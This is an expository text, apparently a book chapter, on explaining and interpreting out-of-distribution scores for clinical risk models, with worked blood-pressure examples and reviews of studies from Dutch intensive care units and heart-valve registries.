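A percentile shows how unusual a patient is, but not in what way. The patient with a blood pressure of 150/55 scores far above the 95th percentile. The reason could be a typing error, a leaking heart valve (which can widen the gap between the two pressures) or a kind of patient the training hospital rarely treated. A doctor would respond differently to each. Explanations are meant to narrow down the reason by showing which values, or which parts of an image, raised the score.

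### Reconstruction error for each variable

For an autoencoder, the simplest explanation is a list of the variables with the largest squared reconstruction errors. This takes no extra computing, and the screen can show the reconstructed values next to the recorded ones. For a blood pressure of 150/55, the simplified autoencoder described earlier would show 120/75, with a squared error of 4 for each pressure.

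The list can point to the wrong variable, because one odd value also changes the network's reconstruction of the others. Suppose a patient has an average blood pressure of 120/75 and someone types 180 for the systolic value. The standardised values are now (4, 0), and the autoencoder replaces both with their average, 2, which corresponds to a pressure of 150/95. The error is again 4 on each pressure, so the correct diastolic reading looks as suspicious as the typing error.

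*Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (Takeishi, 2019) gives an example of this from data on cars sold in 2004, using a linear method much like the simplified autoencoder. Each car had 11 recorded values, such as price and weight. Takeishi took 87 test cars and replaced one value at a time with the highest value of that type among the 87, which made 957 trials. In one trial, the weight was altered, but the largest error was on engine size.

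One remedy is to trace the errors back to the inputs that caused them. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) first selects the variables with the largest errors, then uses SHAP, a method for estimating Shapley attributions, to find which inputs affected each error. Takeishi instead computed Shapley attributions for the total error, and these identified the altered value more reliably than the raw errors did.

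### Shapley attribution of the score

Shapley attribution comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. Here the variables are the players and the OOD score is the payoff. The method adds the variables one at a time, records how much each one changes the score, and averages over all the orders in which they could be added. It also needs a baseline to stand in for variables that have not been added yet.

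*Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances* (Mayrhofer and Filzmoser, 2022) uses the mean as the baseline. For the patient with 150/55, the calculation starts at the average reading of 120/75, where the squared distance D² is 0. Changing the systolic value to 150 raises D² to 11.1. Changing the diastolic value to 55 then raises it by 28.9, to 40. In the other order, the diastolic value adds 11.1 and the systolic value adds 28.9. Averaged over the two orders, each pressure contributes (11.1 + 28.9)/2 = 20.

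With many variables there are far too many orders to try, but for this score Mayrhofer and Filzmoser prove a shortcut. The share of variable k is

φₖ = (vₖ − μₖ) × Σⱼ ωⱼₖ(vⱼ − μⱼ),

where the ωⱼₖ are the entries of Σ⁻¹, the inverted covariance matrix that the distance already uses. The shares always add up to D². They can be negative: for a patient with 150/85, D² is 5, of which systolic pressure contributes 6.7 and diastolic pressure −1.7, because a slightly raised diastolic value makes the high systolic one less surprising.

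So the screen would attribute 20 points to each pressure for the patient with 150/55. These shares are correct, but they don't show that the combination of pressures is rare. The patient in a hypertensive crisis, with 210/135, gets the same 20 and 20 because both values are extreme, even though they are related in the usual way. The table compares these shares with a split of the same scores into one part for the sum of the two standardised pressures and one for their difference.

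| Patient | D² | Share of systolic | Share of diastolic | Part from the sum | Part from the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150/95 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 0 |
| 150/55 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| 210/135 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| 180/75 (typing error) | 44.4 | 44.4 | 0 | 4.4 | 40 |

The last two columns distinguish patients who look alike by their shares. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) uses this idea for data with many variables. Its score adds up how far a case stands out along many directions, each a combination of variables, and the directions that contribute most are the explanation. It also marks each responsible variable as too high or too low. For 150/55 that would be "systolic high, diastolic low", which is more useful to a doctor than 20 and 20. But a direction can combine dozens of laboratory values, and it's hard to see how a doctor would use such a direction.

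Mayrhofer and Filzmoser show combinations with an interaction index for each pair of variables. In the two-pressure example, the index is the D² for both values together minus the D² for each value with the other at its mean. For 150/55 that gives 40 − 11.1 − 11.1 = 17.8, and the positive sign means that the combination is more unusual than the separate values suggest. For 210/135 it gives 40 − 100 − 100 = −160, so the combination makes the patient much less unusual than the separate values suggest. The 56 variables in the Amsterdam data would give 1,540 pairs, so a screen could show only the few with the largest indices.

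#### The baseline changes the answer

With the mean as the baseline, the mistyped systolic pressure in 180/75 gets all 44.4 points, as it should. Another version of Shapley attribution leaves a missing variable out of the calculation instead of setting it to its mean. Systolic pressure alone then scores 4² = 16 and diastolic pressure alone scores 0, so the shares are (16 + 44.4)/2 = 30.2 for systolic pressure and (0 + 28.4)/2 = 14.2 for diastolic pressure. The diastolic reading is exactly average, yet its share is more than twice the 95th percentile threshold of 6.0 for the whole score.

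Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, studied this version with two correlated sensors, only one of which gave altered readings. In some of their simulations, the larger the alteration, the more often the test also flagged the unaltered sensor, until it did so almost every time. Judging each sensor by its own reading worked better in those cases. Blum et al. also prove that the two approaches give identical results when the sensors are independent.

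Judging each value separately would explain a blood pressure of 150/55 poorly, though, because each pressure on its own accounts for only 4 of the 40 points. I don't expect any single rule to suit both the typing error and the rare combination, so developers should at least state in the tool which baseline they chose.

### The most similar training patients

Doctors compare patients all the time, so they may find a few similar records easier to understand than a list of shares. For a patient with a blood pressure of 150/55, the closest of 1,000 training patients might have 135/65. Comparing the two makes it fairly obvious that nobody in the training data had such a wide gap between the pressures.

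However, there is always a closest patient, even when that patient is nothing like the one being treated. The screen therefore needs to show what distance counts as close. It also has to avoid encouraging clinicians to read the neighbours' outcomes as a forecast, because three similar patients who did well are weak evidence about a fourth.

van Daalen, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology*, provide such a scale by placing a new patient's distance within the range of distances seen in training. Their example is a model for rare tumours of the thymus, a gland in the chest. It sorts tumours into low and high risk using two features of a CT scan, roughly how round the tumour is and how bright its brightest parts are. The model learned from only 100 patients, and the radiologists wanted to know how far they could trust it for a new one.

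The report for a new patient gives the distance to the nearest low-risk and the nearest high-risk training patient. Within the low-risk group, distances ranged from 0.04 to 2.45, with a median of 0.20 and an upper quartile of 0.34. A traffic light is amber for distances between the median and the upper quartile. For example, the model gave a 10% probability of high risk for a 67-year-old man with prostate cancer whose scan happened to show a mass in the chest. He was 0.99 from the nearest high-risk patient and 0.21 from the nearest low-risk one, so he got an amber light.

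The researchers prefer colours to numbers because they worry that doctors will treat a number as a "magic cutoff". Printing 0.21 next to the median and the quartiles seems to address that worry better than a colour does, because a traffic light has cut-offs too, and the same man would have got a different colour at 0.19.

They also combine the two distances into one uncertainty score for each class:

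uncertainty for a class = (distance to the nearest patient in that class)² / distance to the nearest patient in the other class.

A value near 0 is meant to be reassuring, but one of the test patients shows how it can mislead. The model gave this patient a 98% probability of high risk, but the tumour turned out to be low-risk. The nearest high-risk patient was 0.51 away and the nearest low-risk one 3.83 away, so the uncertainty for high risk was only 0.07. The score was small because the low-risk patients were so far away. The high-risk patients were not close either, since 0.51 is above the upper quartile of 0.38 for distances within the high-risk group. Comparing the plain distance with the usual distances in that group would have given a warning that the combined score did not.

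Neither number helped for another patient, whose tumour was high-risk. The nearest low-risk patient was 0.19 away, slightly closer than the median, and the nearest high-risk patient was 0.34 away.

### Variables that matter for the prediction

The explanations so far treat every variable alike, so a patient can be flagged for a value that has no bearing on the outcome. Lu and Ishwaran (2026) point out in *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* that the training data may still adequately support a prediction for such a patient, and their score leaves out variables unrelated to the outcome.

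The method starts from a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. Each tree sorts patients by rules such as "age over 60 and systolic pressure under 140". To test whether age matters, the method removes the condition on age and checks whether the patients who now fit the rule have different outcomes. If they consistently do across many rules, age gets a high priority. The method discards variables that make little difference.

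The same relaxed rules select the comparison patients. A training patient ranks high if they often fit the new patient's rules when one condition, on any variable, is removed. The score is the new patient's average distance from the top-ranked group, measured only on the priority variables and weighted by priority. A clinician could therefore see a short list of variables, all relevant to the outcome, and the comparison patients.

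Lu and Ishwaran compared five versions of the method on 61 datasets. The full version had an average rank of 1.84, where 1 is best, and the version that measured distance on all variables had 3.25. The test favored their approach, because they put the artificial anomalies in variables that predict the outcome. Even so, when they distorted the tails of those variables without going beyond the observed range, several older methods that ignore the outcome did better than theirs.

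I think the two-pressure example shows a more serious problem. If diastolic pressure had no link with readmission in the training data, this score would ignore it and would not flag 150/55. That is right if diastolic pressure really is irrelevant. But a leaking heart valve could well affect readmission, and training data with hardly any such patients cannot show that. The score is meant to detect unfamiliar patients, but it relies on what the forest learned from familiar ones about which features matter.

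### Explaining a flagged image

A list of unusual variables doesn't help with an image, because individual pixels mean little to a clinician. One alternative is a map that shows which regions are unusual. *Training Auxiliary Prototypical Classifiers for Explainable Anomaly Detection in Medical Image Segmentation* (Cho, Park and Choo) does this for networks that outline organs and other structures on a scan. The method learns a prototype, or typical example, of each kind of tissue and of the background. For each small region of the scan, it measures how far the network's internal features are from the nearest prototype. The sum of these distances is the OOD score, and a map of them over the image is the explanation.

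The map is always consistent with the score because both are made from the same numbers. A few very large distances can make everything else on the map hard to see, so Cho and colleagues rescale it using images held back from training. The map shows the doctor where to look, but not whether a bright patch is a new disease, a metal implant or a fault in the scanner.

Concept-based explanations are meant to show what is missing. In *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder, which represents a network's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few active for any one image. For each class, they take the 20 features with the highest average activity in training images of that class and add them into a single concept vector.

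The network first predicts a class for the new image. The method then adds that class's concept vector to the network's internal activity for the image and measures how much the class score changes. The score should change little if the image already has the typical features of its class, and more if the image is unfamiliar. The AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images was 0.95 for microscope images of bowel tissue and 0.94 for scans of the retina. For endoscopy it was 0.80, worse than the 0.84 of a Mahalanobis distance. The researchers suspect that 2,400 training images were too few to learn good concepts.

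To check that the features meant something, the researchers showed a clinical expert groups of familiar images that strongly activated the same feature, together with an unfamiliar image that barely activated it. The expert, who did not know how the images had been chosen, found shared signs in the familiar images, such as the opening of the pylorus (the outlet of the stomach) or traces of bile, and noticed that the unfamiliar image lacked them. This is encouraging, but it is one expert's opinion, and many real flags will be less clear-cut than these deliberately chosen examples. The signs the expert named also come from endoscopy, where the method detected unfamiliar images least well.

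### Two tests of an explanation

Clinicians cannot easily tell whether an explanation is faithful to the score, so developers have to test it beforehand. Zadorozhny and colleagues propose two tests in their work on Amsterdam intensive care data.

Developers can test an explanation method on patients who differ from the training data for a known reason. They split the patients on a single variable, such as age, and train the detector on only one side of the split. They then score the patients on the other side and use SHAP to see which variables drove those scores. If the explanation works, age should account for a large share of the scores.

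In the other test, clinicians judge whether the variables that contribute most to a patient's score are medically relevant. The developers take the patients with the highest scores in ordinary test data, rank the variables behind each score with SHAP, and show the clinicians each patient's values next to the averages in the data.

Zadorozhny and colleagues describe both procedures but report no results for either, such as how often the splitting variable ranked first or what clinicians thought of the highest-scoring patients. Their work therefore offers a way to check explanations of OOD scores in intensive care, but does not yet show that the explanations pass these checks.

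A poor result on the age test would also need careful interpretation because, as the researchers warn, Shapley attributions tend to spread over correlated variables. Their data include creatinine, urea, the ratio of the two and urine output, which all reflect how well the kidneys work. If the developers had split the data by creatinine, its share might be divided among all four. The explanation would then appear to fail the test, although a doctor who saw "kidney function" would have understood it at once. Adding up the shares of related variables before showing them seems an easy improvement.

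The researchers do report computing time. Explaining one patient's score with SHAP took about 1.75 seconds for the autoencoder and for a simpler linear method. It took 24 seconds for the normalizing flow, 34 for a variational autoencoder (a probabilistic version of the autoencoder), 46 for a method based on Gaussian processes and 68 for the local outlier factor. The researchers describe the two fast methods as almost 30 times faster than the rest, but the reported times show a range of 14 to 39 times.

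The flow and the variational autoencoder were the most consistent detectors in these experiments, so a hospital may have to choose between good detection and quick explanations. The delay is manageable if the tool explains only the scores of flagged patients. On a ward of 30 patients, explaining every score from the flow would take 12 minutes, while explaining one or two takes less than a minute.

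### What a correct explanation leaves open

Even an explanation that passes both tests covers only why a patient is unusual, which need not be why the model predicted a particular risk. The patients with blood pressures of 150/95 and 150/55 have different OOD scores only because their diastolic pressures differ. The simple readmission model described earlier ignores diastolic pressure, so it gives both patients a risk of 12%. Many tools already list the variables behind a predicted risk, and doctors may well confuse that list with one for the OOD score if the two appear side by side in the same style.

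#### Missing values and recording habits

The score is calculated from the patient's record, so a value the software filled in can cause a flag that the true value would not. Suppose a patient has a systolic pressure of 150 and nobody has entered the diastolic value, so the software fills in the average, 75. D² is then 11.1 and the patient is flagged. With the true diastolic value of 95, D² would have been 4.4 and there would be no flag. Shapley attribution with the mean as the baseline hides the cause, because it assigns all 11.1 points to the measured systolic pressure and none to the filled-in diastolic value. An explanation should therefore mark every filled-in value, including those with a share of zero.

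Recording habits can also affect the score. The Amsterdam variables include whether staff measured cardiac output in the last 24 hours, and whether they measured troponin, a marker of heart damage. A patient may look unusual because a doctor ordered a test that was seldom ordered at the hospital that supplied the training data. The doctor may have been worried about the patient or may have been following a different routine.

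People can spot outright errors more easily than software can. *Rethinking Explainable Disease Prediction* (2025) describes a system that predicts blood clots around catheters and checks each value against the training data. For one patient, it flagged a platelet count of 2,300 and a haemoglobin of 1,350 as clear outliers, "likely due to data entry errors or extreme physiological abnormalities", and recommended clinical verification. Divided by ten, both numbers would be ordinary in the usual units, so a misplaced decimal point seems likely. By design, the system does not distinguish a rare patient from bad data. It is sensible to leave that to someone who can examine the patient or repeat the blood test.

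#### Plausible explanations

A flag can have a convincing medical explanation and still not matter. Lu and Ishwaran's study of oesophageal cancer shows how persuasive a score can be. They held out patients who had deeply invasive tumours, cancer in the lymph nodes, and at least a minimum number of nodes removed, and trained on everyone else. As they raised that minimum in steps from 0 to 30, the average OOD score of the held-out patients fell. They take this as support for removing about 30 nodes when surgeons suspect a deeply invasive tumour, in line with an earlier survival analysis.

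But at a minimum of 0, the training data contained no patients with such tumours and affected nodes. At a minimum of 30, they contained all such patients who had fewer than 30 nodes removed, so the held-out patients were bound to look more familiar, whether or not surgery helped them. That familiarity is no evidence of how many nodes a surgeon should remove, which has to be decided from survival data.

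Detectors can also be right for the wrong reasons, which researchers call the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared the pixels that drove each score with the pixels where the anomaly was, and found that every detector it examined relied on the wrong pixels in at least some cases. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports that in factory inspection such a detector can systematically miss a wide range of defects. Explanations are useful here mainly to developers, because an absurd explanation reveals a faulty detector, although a sensible one is much weaker evidence that the detector is sound.

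A more relevant test is to ask experts whether an alert was worthwhile. In *Conditional Outlier Detection for Clinical Alerting*, Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues (2026) did this with the records of 4,486 heart surgery patients. The more unusual the case, the more often the expert panel favoured an alert. However, their system looked for unusual treatment decisions rather than unusual patients. An expert can say that a missing drug order looks like a mistake and should be corrected, but being an unusual patient is not something a clinician can correct, so a good result for their alerts may not carry over to OOD flags.

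### A specimen message

A bedside message can't include all of this, but it can describe the patient's data, the model's past performance and the limits of the flag separately. The description of performance should be based on the outcomes of similar patients. If there are too few of them, the message should state that. The example below uses the patient with a blood pressure of 150/55 and the readmission model that ignores diastolic pressure.

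> *In this illustration, the patient, the hospital and all the figures are invented.* The model predicts a 12% risk of readmission to intensive care, and this patient's blood pressure has been flagged as unusual. We compared it with that of 999 earlier patients from the hospital where we developed the model, and this patient's score is higher than all of theirs. About 1 in 20 ordinary patients gets this warning, but only about 1 in 1,000 would score this high. The unusual feature is the combination of a systolic pressure of 150 and a diastolic pressure of 55. Neither is very rare alone, but patients with a systolic pressure near 150 nearly always had a diastolic pressure between 79 and 103. Both values come from the record, not from the software filling in missing data, and are worth checking for typing errors. We don't know how well the model works for such patients, because we have outcomes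 for only three with a similar combination. The warning does not mean that 12% is wrong, and it does not show whether the real risk is higher or lower. The model does not use diastolic pressure, so the unusual combination is not a reason for the 12%.

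## Does a high score mean the prediction is wrong?

A high OOD score does not by itself mean that the prediction is wrong. The score measures how unfamiliar the patient's data are, while an error is a mismatch between the prediction and the outcome, so a prediction can be right for an unfamiliar patient or wrong for a familiar one. Some models perform worse on high-scoring patients, but how much worse depends on the model, the hospital and the measure of error.

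### Four combinations

Usually, the patient resembles the training data and the prediction is sound. But the prediction for such a patient can still be wrong, for example when the record lacks the information that determines the outcome, and the score does not detect this.

A model can also do well on unfamiliar data. *A public generalizable AI tool for automated segmentation of coronal brain tissue* describes a network that outlines brain tissue in photographs. The Dice score measures how much an outline overlaps with the correct one, and a perfect match scores 1. The network's median score was 0.985 on 159 new photographs from two collections used in training, and 0.981 on 218 photographs from a collection that was not used in training. A detector could have correctly flagged all 218 as unfamiliar, even though most of the outlines were good.

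The fourth combination is an unfamiliar patient with a wrong prediction. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* deals with classifiers that identify tumours from chemical marks on their DNA. These classifiers can choose only among the tumour types in their training data, so a patient with any other type will get a wrong label. In rare cases the classifier gives that label with high confidence.

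A readmission model is never in that position, because every patient either returns to intensive care or does not. But a wrong prediction is harder to define. A predicted risk of 12% can be correct even for a patient who does return, so one patient's outcome cannot show whether the prediction was wrong.

A flag concerns one patient, but researchers have to look for errors across groups of patients. They can check calibration, AUROC or the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 if it occurred, 0 if it did not). A lower Brier score is better. For a prediction of 12%, the squared difference is 0.0144 if the patient stays well and 0.7744 if the patient returns.

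### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor should catch a model's errors, and that researchers should grade it on how many it catches. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs for which its answer is correct:

scope = {v : model's answer for v = correct answer for v}.

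A perfect monitor would accept every input in this set and reject all others. In their view, OOD detection is a substitute for this task. It relies on the assumption that a model does well on data like its training data and badly on everything else.

One of their examples is a network that names the objects in small photographs. It named 93.7% of the original images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% when the researchers raised the brightness by a factor of two, 55.2% at a factor of three and 37.9% at a factor of four. The images do not become out-of-distribution at any obvious point in this series. A monitor that rejected every image at a factor of two would discard about four correct answers for each error it caught.

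The researchers then asked how safe a model would be with a perfect OOD detector. They could simulate one because they knew where each image came from. They paired each of three collections of familiar images with nine unfamiliar sets. Three of these sets contained new kinds of object, three had images with altered brightness, sharpness or resolution, and three had adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. Running every pairing on two networks gave 54 tests.

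In the tests with new kinds of object, the network was wrong on every image the perfect detector rejected, because the network had no correct label to choose. The detector still missed the network's errors on familiar images, so the median share of all errors it caught was below 93%. In the tests with altered images and attacks, it caught a smaller share and also rejected many correct answers.

The brightness figures show how this happens. Suppose a test contains 10,000 original images and 10,000 at a brightness factor of three. The network makes 630 errors on the originals and 4,480 on the brightened images. A perfect OOD detector would reject all the brightened images, so it would catch 88% of the errors but also discard 5,520 correct answers.

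Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that the ranking depended on the task. One of them, Outside-the-Box, was the most likely to catch the network's errors but did not stand out at spotting unfamiliar images. A hospital that picks a detector by its AUROC for unfamiliar patients may therefore miss the one that catches the most errors.

#### Why unfamiliarity serves as a stand-in

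However, nobody knows at the moment of use which predictions are wrong. If doctors knew which patients would return to intensive care, they would not need the model. An OOD score is available at that moment because it needs only the input, not the correct answer. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which Guérin co-wrote, concedes that a model's scope is purely theoretical, because mapping it would require the correct answer for every possible input.

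Errors can be hard to identify even in hindsight. Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) note in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* that finding failures by hand is slow and impractical at scale, and that a hospital may have to repeat the work whenever the model changes.

This reply justifies using unfamiliarity as a stand-in for error at the bedside, but developers should still test on past cases whether unfamiliar patients get worse predictions. A readmission model suits this test because the outcome is known within a week. The test is most reliable on cases from before the warning goes live, because afterwards a doctor may keep a flagged patient in intensive care for longer, which may change the outcome.

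Dario and colleagues tested two monitors on a network that finds the runway in simulated images from landing aircraft. The first flagged images whose brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) or number of edges was unusual. The second flagged images for which the network's internal features were unlike those it had when its predictions were correct. The table converts their results to counts per 1,000 images.

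| What the monitor checks | Flagged and wrong | Flagged and right | Unflagged and wrong | Unflagged and right | Errors among flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image | 41 | 150 | 161 | 648 | 21% |
| The network's internal features | 40 | 66 | 162 | 732 | 38% |

The network was wrong about 20% of all the images, so a flag for an unfamiliar image was almost useless for telling whether the network had made an error. A flag from the second monitor was more useful.

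The result was different when the researchers added random noise to the images. With heavy noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of them. The first monitor flagged every image, so it caught every error, while the second caught only about one error in 17. But the first monitor also flagged nearly every image with mild noise, and the network was still right on about two thirds of those. The monitor detected noise reliably, but its flags did not show which noisy images the network would get wrong.

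Tests against real clinical failures are rare in medical imaging, according to Bennett and colleagues. They ran one on a network already in use for outlining the liver on CT scans. Three readers rated the outlines for 400 scans, and the majority judged that 13 needed major edits. The best detector flagged all 13, along with about 46 acceptable outlines, so roughly one in five flagged outlines needed major edits. A score based on the network's confidence caught seven of the 13.

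The paper describes all its methods as OOD detection, but the best one measures how much the outlines drawn by five versions of the network differ, not how unusual the scan is. Its success is therefore good evidence that a monitor can find failures, but not that scoring scans by how unusual they are would find them.

### Readmission in three Dutch hospitals

Dam and colleagues tested the link between unfamiliarity and performance in 44,837 intensive care patients. Within a week, 6.9% of the 19,417 patients from OLVG, 7.1% of the 10,092 from Maasstad and 5.9% of the 15,328 from Amsterdam University Medical Center (Amsterdam UMC) had been readmitted or had died.

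The researchers trained one prediction model for each of the three hospitals and a fourth on the pooled data from OLVG and Maasstad. All four used the same 52 variables and combined many small decision trees. The researchers repeated the training and testing five times with different splits of the data, each time holding back a fifth of the patients for testing. They did not calibrate the predicted risks because they wanted to see how well each model would transfer without adjustment.

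To compute the OOD scores, they trained one autoencoder on the pooled data and one for each hospital. They expected poor performance to be more likely when the score was high.

On Amsterdam UMC patients, the hospital's own model had an AUROC of 0.765, compared with 0.711 for the pooled model, 0.705 for the OLVG model and 0.697 for the Maasstad model. When the researchers grouped patients by OOD score, the Amsterdam UMC model performed worse as the score rose, while the other models' performance was lower but fairly steady. Above the 99th percentile, all the models declined, and the size of the drop did not differ significantly between them.

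The scores in the first of these results came from the pooled autoencoder, so a high score meant that a patient was unlike those at OLVG and Maasstad. The model that got worse was not trained on data from either hospital, so its decline is not good evidence that unfamiliarity causes errors. The models that were trained on their data, for which the pooled score came closest to measuring unfamiliarity, performed about equally well over most of the range.

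Heart surgery patients seem to explain much of this. When the researchers left them out, all the models performed about equally well. These patients seldom return to intensive care, so a model can raise its AUROC by ranking them below everyone else. The Amsterdam UMC model relied most on whether staff had measured a heart enzyme, which probably helped it rank these patients low. Among patients who had not had heart surgery, its AUROC was only 0.681. If patients with similar OOD scores tend to be of the same type, grouping them by score leaves fewer of these easy comparisons within each group. The model's AUROC could then fall without any individual prediction getting worse.

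The decline above the 99th percentile is better evidence that very high scores indicate less reliable predictions, because it affected every model. But it rests on few patients. One percent of an Amsterdam UMC test set is about 30 people, and at the hospital's average rate only two of them would have the outcome.

#### A good ranking with the wrong risks

The clearest prediction errors in the study were for heart surgery patients at Amsterdam UMC. The table compares the average predicted risks with the actual outcomes.

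| Amsterdam UMC patients | Heart surgery: average risk | Heart surgery: AUROC | Other patients: average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 2.2% | – | 9.2% |
| Amsterdam UMC model | 3.2% | 0.773 | 8.1% |
| OLVG model | 8.5% | 0.756 | 11.3% |
| Maasstad model | 6.0% | 0.709 | 7.6% |
| Pooled model | 6.8% | 0.759 | 9.3% |

The OLVG model predicted almost four times the observed rate for heart surgery patients, but it ranked them nearly as well as the hospital's own model did. A doctor would have done reasonably well using it to decide which of two patients should leave intensive care first, but would have kept far too many patients there by keeping everyone with a predicted risk above 5%.

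Unfamiliarity does not explain these errors well. OLVG performs heart surgery, and most of the patients in its test data had undergone it. Maasstad does not perform heart surgery, so its model was trained on far less data about such patients. As one would expect, Maasstad's model ranked patients less accurately, but its average prediction of 6.0% was closer to the actual rate than the OLVG model's 8.5%.

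The errors may instead come from the concept shift described earlier. Dam and colleagues point out that surgery at OLVG is mostly minimally invasive and that hospitals have strict local rules for admitting and discharging these patients. The pooled model's error was also confined to heart surgery patients, whose risk it overestimated threefold. It was almost exactly right on average for everyone else.

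### Heart valve patients sorted by similarity

The 2026 framework from Azizmalayeri and colleagues makes this kind of comparison a standard part of testing a model at a new hospital. Such a test usually gives one overall result. If that result is poor, the model may perform poorly in general, or it may perform well for patients like those in the development data (the records used to build the model) and poorly for others. The framework scores each new patient's similarity to the development data to distinguish these two cases.

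The researchers tried it on models that predict death within 30 days of a catheter procedure to replace the aortic valve. They used the five largest centres in a Dutch registry, with 10,693 patients, of whom 3.3% died. They treated each centre in turn as the new hospital and fitted a logistic regression to data from the other four. They measured similarity with an autoencoder and counted patients as dissimilar if they scored above the 90th percentile of scores in the development data.

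The Brier score was much worse for dissimilar patients in all five hospitals. A hospital's overall score is the average of its two groups' scores, weighted by group size, so it can hide a large gap between them. The dissimilar group was small at hospitals 2 and 3, so the researchers would use the model there unchanged, with a detector to flag those patients. The group was large enough at hospitals 1, 4 and 5 that they recommend adapting the model.

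When patients were divided into ten equal groups by similarity, error rose as similarity fell at every hospital, but the pattern varied. At hospital 4, error rose gradually and then jumped in the least similar group. That hospital had about 78 deaths, an average of eight per group, so the exact shape of its curve is uncertain.

The Brier score also tends to be higher where deaths are more common. If a model gave every patient in a group the group's true death rate r, its Brier score would be r(1 − r), which is 0.029 for a death rate of 3% and 0.056 for one of 6%. So if dissimilar patients died more often, their score would look worse even with perfectly calibrated risks. There was also a gap in AUROC, which does not depend on the death rate in this way, so the death rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

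They then gave more weight to the new hospital's patients who resembled those in the development data, so that its mix of patients matched that of the other four. At hospitals 1, 3 and 4, this removed most or all of the gap with the other hospitals, which suggests that the difference in patients had caused it. A gap remained at hospital 5, where the death rate was 2.7% before weighting and 2.8% after, compared with 3.4% at the other hospitals. The researchers suggest that similar patients may have had a different chance of dying there, which would again be a concept shift.

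*Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, a doctoral thesis by Azizmalayeri (2026), reports worse performance for out-of-distribution patients in two further applications, predicting falls and benchmarking intensive care units. Benchmarking compares the deaths in each unit with the number a model predicts, so errors could make a unit with many unusual patients look better or worse than it is.

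The size of the loss also depends on the outcome being predicted. In *CURE-OOD*, the cancer survival models generally ranked patients less accurately when the scanner settings differed from those in training, but the drop was modest for overall survival. These studies make it reasonable to expect worse performance among high-scoring patients, but a hospital still has to measure the difference for its own model.

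### An earlier score for unreliable predictions

Some researchers had already tried to identify poor predictions more directly. Myers, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models*, proposed an "unreliability score" that compares a model's risk estimate with a second estimate based on the same training data:

U = |second estimate − predicted risk|.

If the two estimates disagree, the researchers conclude that the training data are insufficient for a reliable prediction. The second estimate needs only summary statistics from the training data, so a hospital can calculate it without the original records.

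They tested it on the GRACE score, which predicts death within six months of a heart attack or a related emergency, using records from 43,063 patients, of whom about 7% died. For the 1% of predictions with the highest unreliability scores, the GRACE score was less accurate and worse at ranking patients than for the rest. To allow for different death rates, they divided each group's Brier score by the score a model would get by giving everyone the group's average risk. The same adjustment would help in the heart valve study.

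However, U is not an OOD score. In the version tested, the second estimate uses no information about the patient except the predicted risk. Two patients with a predicted risk of 12% therefore always get the same U, even if one has a blood pressure of 150/95 and the other 150/55. This reliance on predicted risk may also explain part of the poorer ranking, because patients with similar predicted risks are harder to rank.

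Myers and colleagues compared U with a "trust score" based on distances to training patients. The trust score is low when a patient is closer to training patients who had the opposite outcome than to those who had the predicted one. For the GRACE score, the 1% of predictions with the lowest trust were about as accurate as the rest. For a second model, which predicts in-hospital stroke, the lowest-trust 1% were more accurate. This result is weak evidence because the data included only 85 strokes among 16,618 patients. Still, a distance that seems sensible may not identify the worst predictions.

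### Three ways to misread a flag

#### "The prediction is wrong"

Most flagged predictions can be right even if a model makes many more errors on unfamiliar patients. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, a 95th percentile threshold flagged 12 unfamiliar patients and 49 familiar ones. If the model gives a yes-or-no answer and is wrong for 10% of familiar patients and 30% of unfamiliar ones, it would make about 8.5 errors among the 61 flagged patients. That is an error rate of 14%, compared with 10.4% among all 1,000 patients. The two rates are close, despite the threefold difference between the groups, because most of the flagged patients are familiar.

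A flag also does not show the direction of any error, so a doctor has no basis for assuming that the true risk is always lower, or always higher, than a flagged prediction. The OLVG model's predictions for heart surgery patients in Amsterdam were too high. Among GRACE predictions, the 1% with the highest unreliability scores were too low, although those in the top 50% tended to be too high.

#### "The patient is sicker"

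An OOD score rises with distance from the usual values in any direction, including towards better health. In the blood pressure example, patients with pressures of 150/95 and 90/55 both have a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4.4. If the usual values come from a ward of very ill people, a patient with nearly normal results might get a high score.

The Dutch heart surgery patients are a real example of patients who differ from the rest without being at higher risk. They accounted for much of the disagreement between the OLVG and Maasstad detectors, yet at OLVG 4.3% of them returned to intensive care or died, compared with 10.8% of the other patients.

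In some hospitals, high scores may well go with worse outcomes, because severe illness often produces extreme laboratory values. A hospital can check by comparing outcome rates at different score levels. Even if it finds a link, the flag may add no information beyond the predicted risk, which already accounts for many of the same values.

#### "The patient is unusual too, so the alarm must be right"

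This misreading is the most tempting because a high predicted risk and a flag seem more convincing together than either does alone, but a single typing error can cause both. For example, if a patient has a normal potassium of 4.5 millimoles per litre, someone might type 45, which is impossible in a living person. The model adds 2 to the log-odds of readmission for any potassium above 6, so the predicted risk jumps from 6% to 32%. If potassium in the training data has a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the typed value is also more than 80 standard deviations above the mean, so the patient gets a flag.

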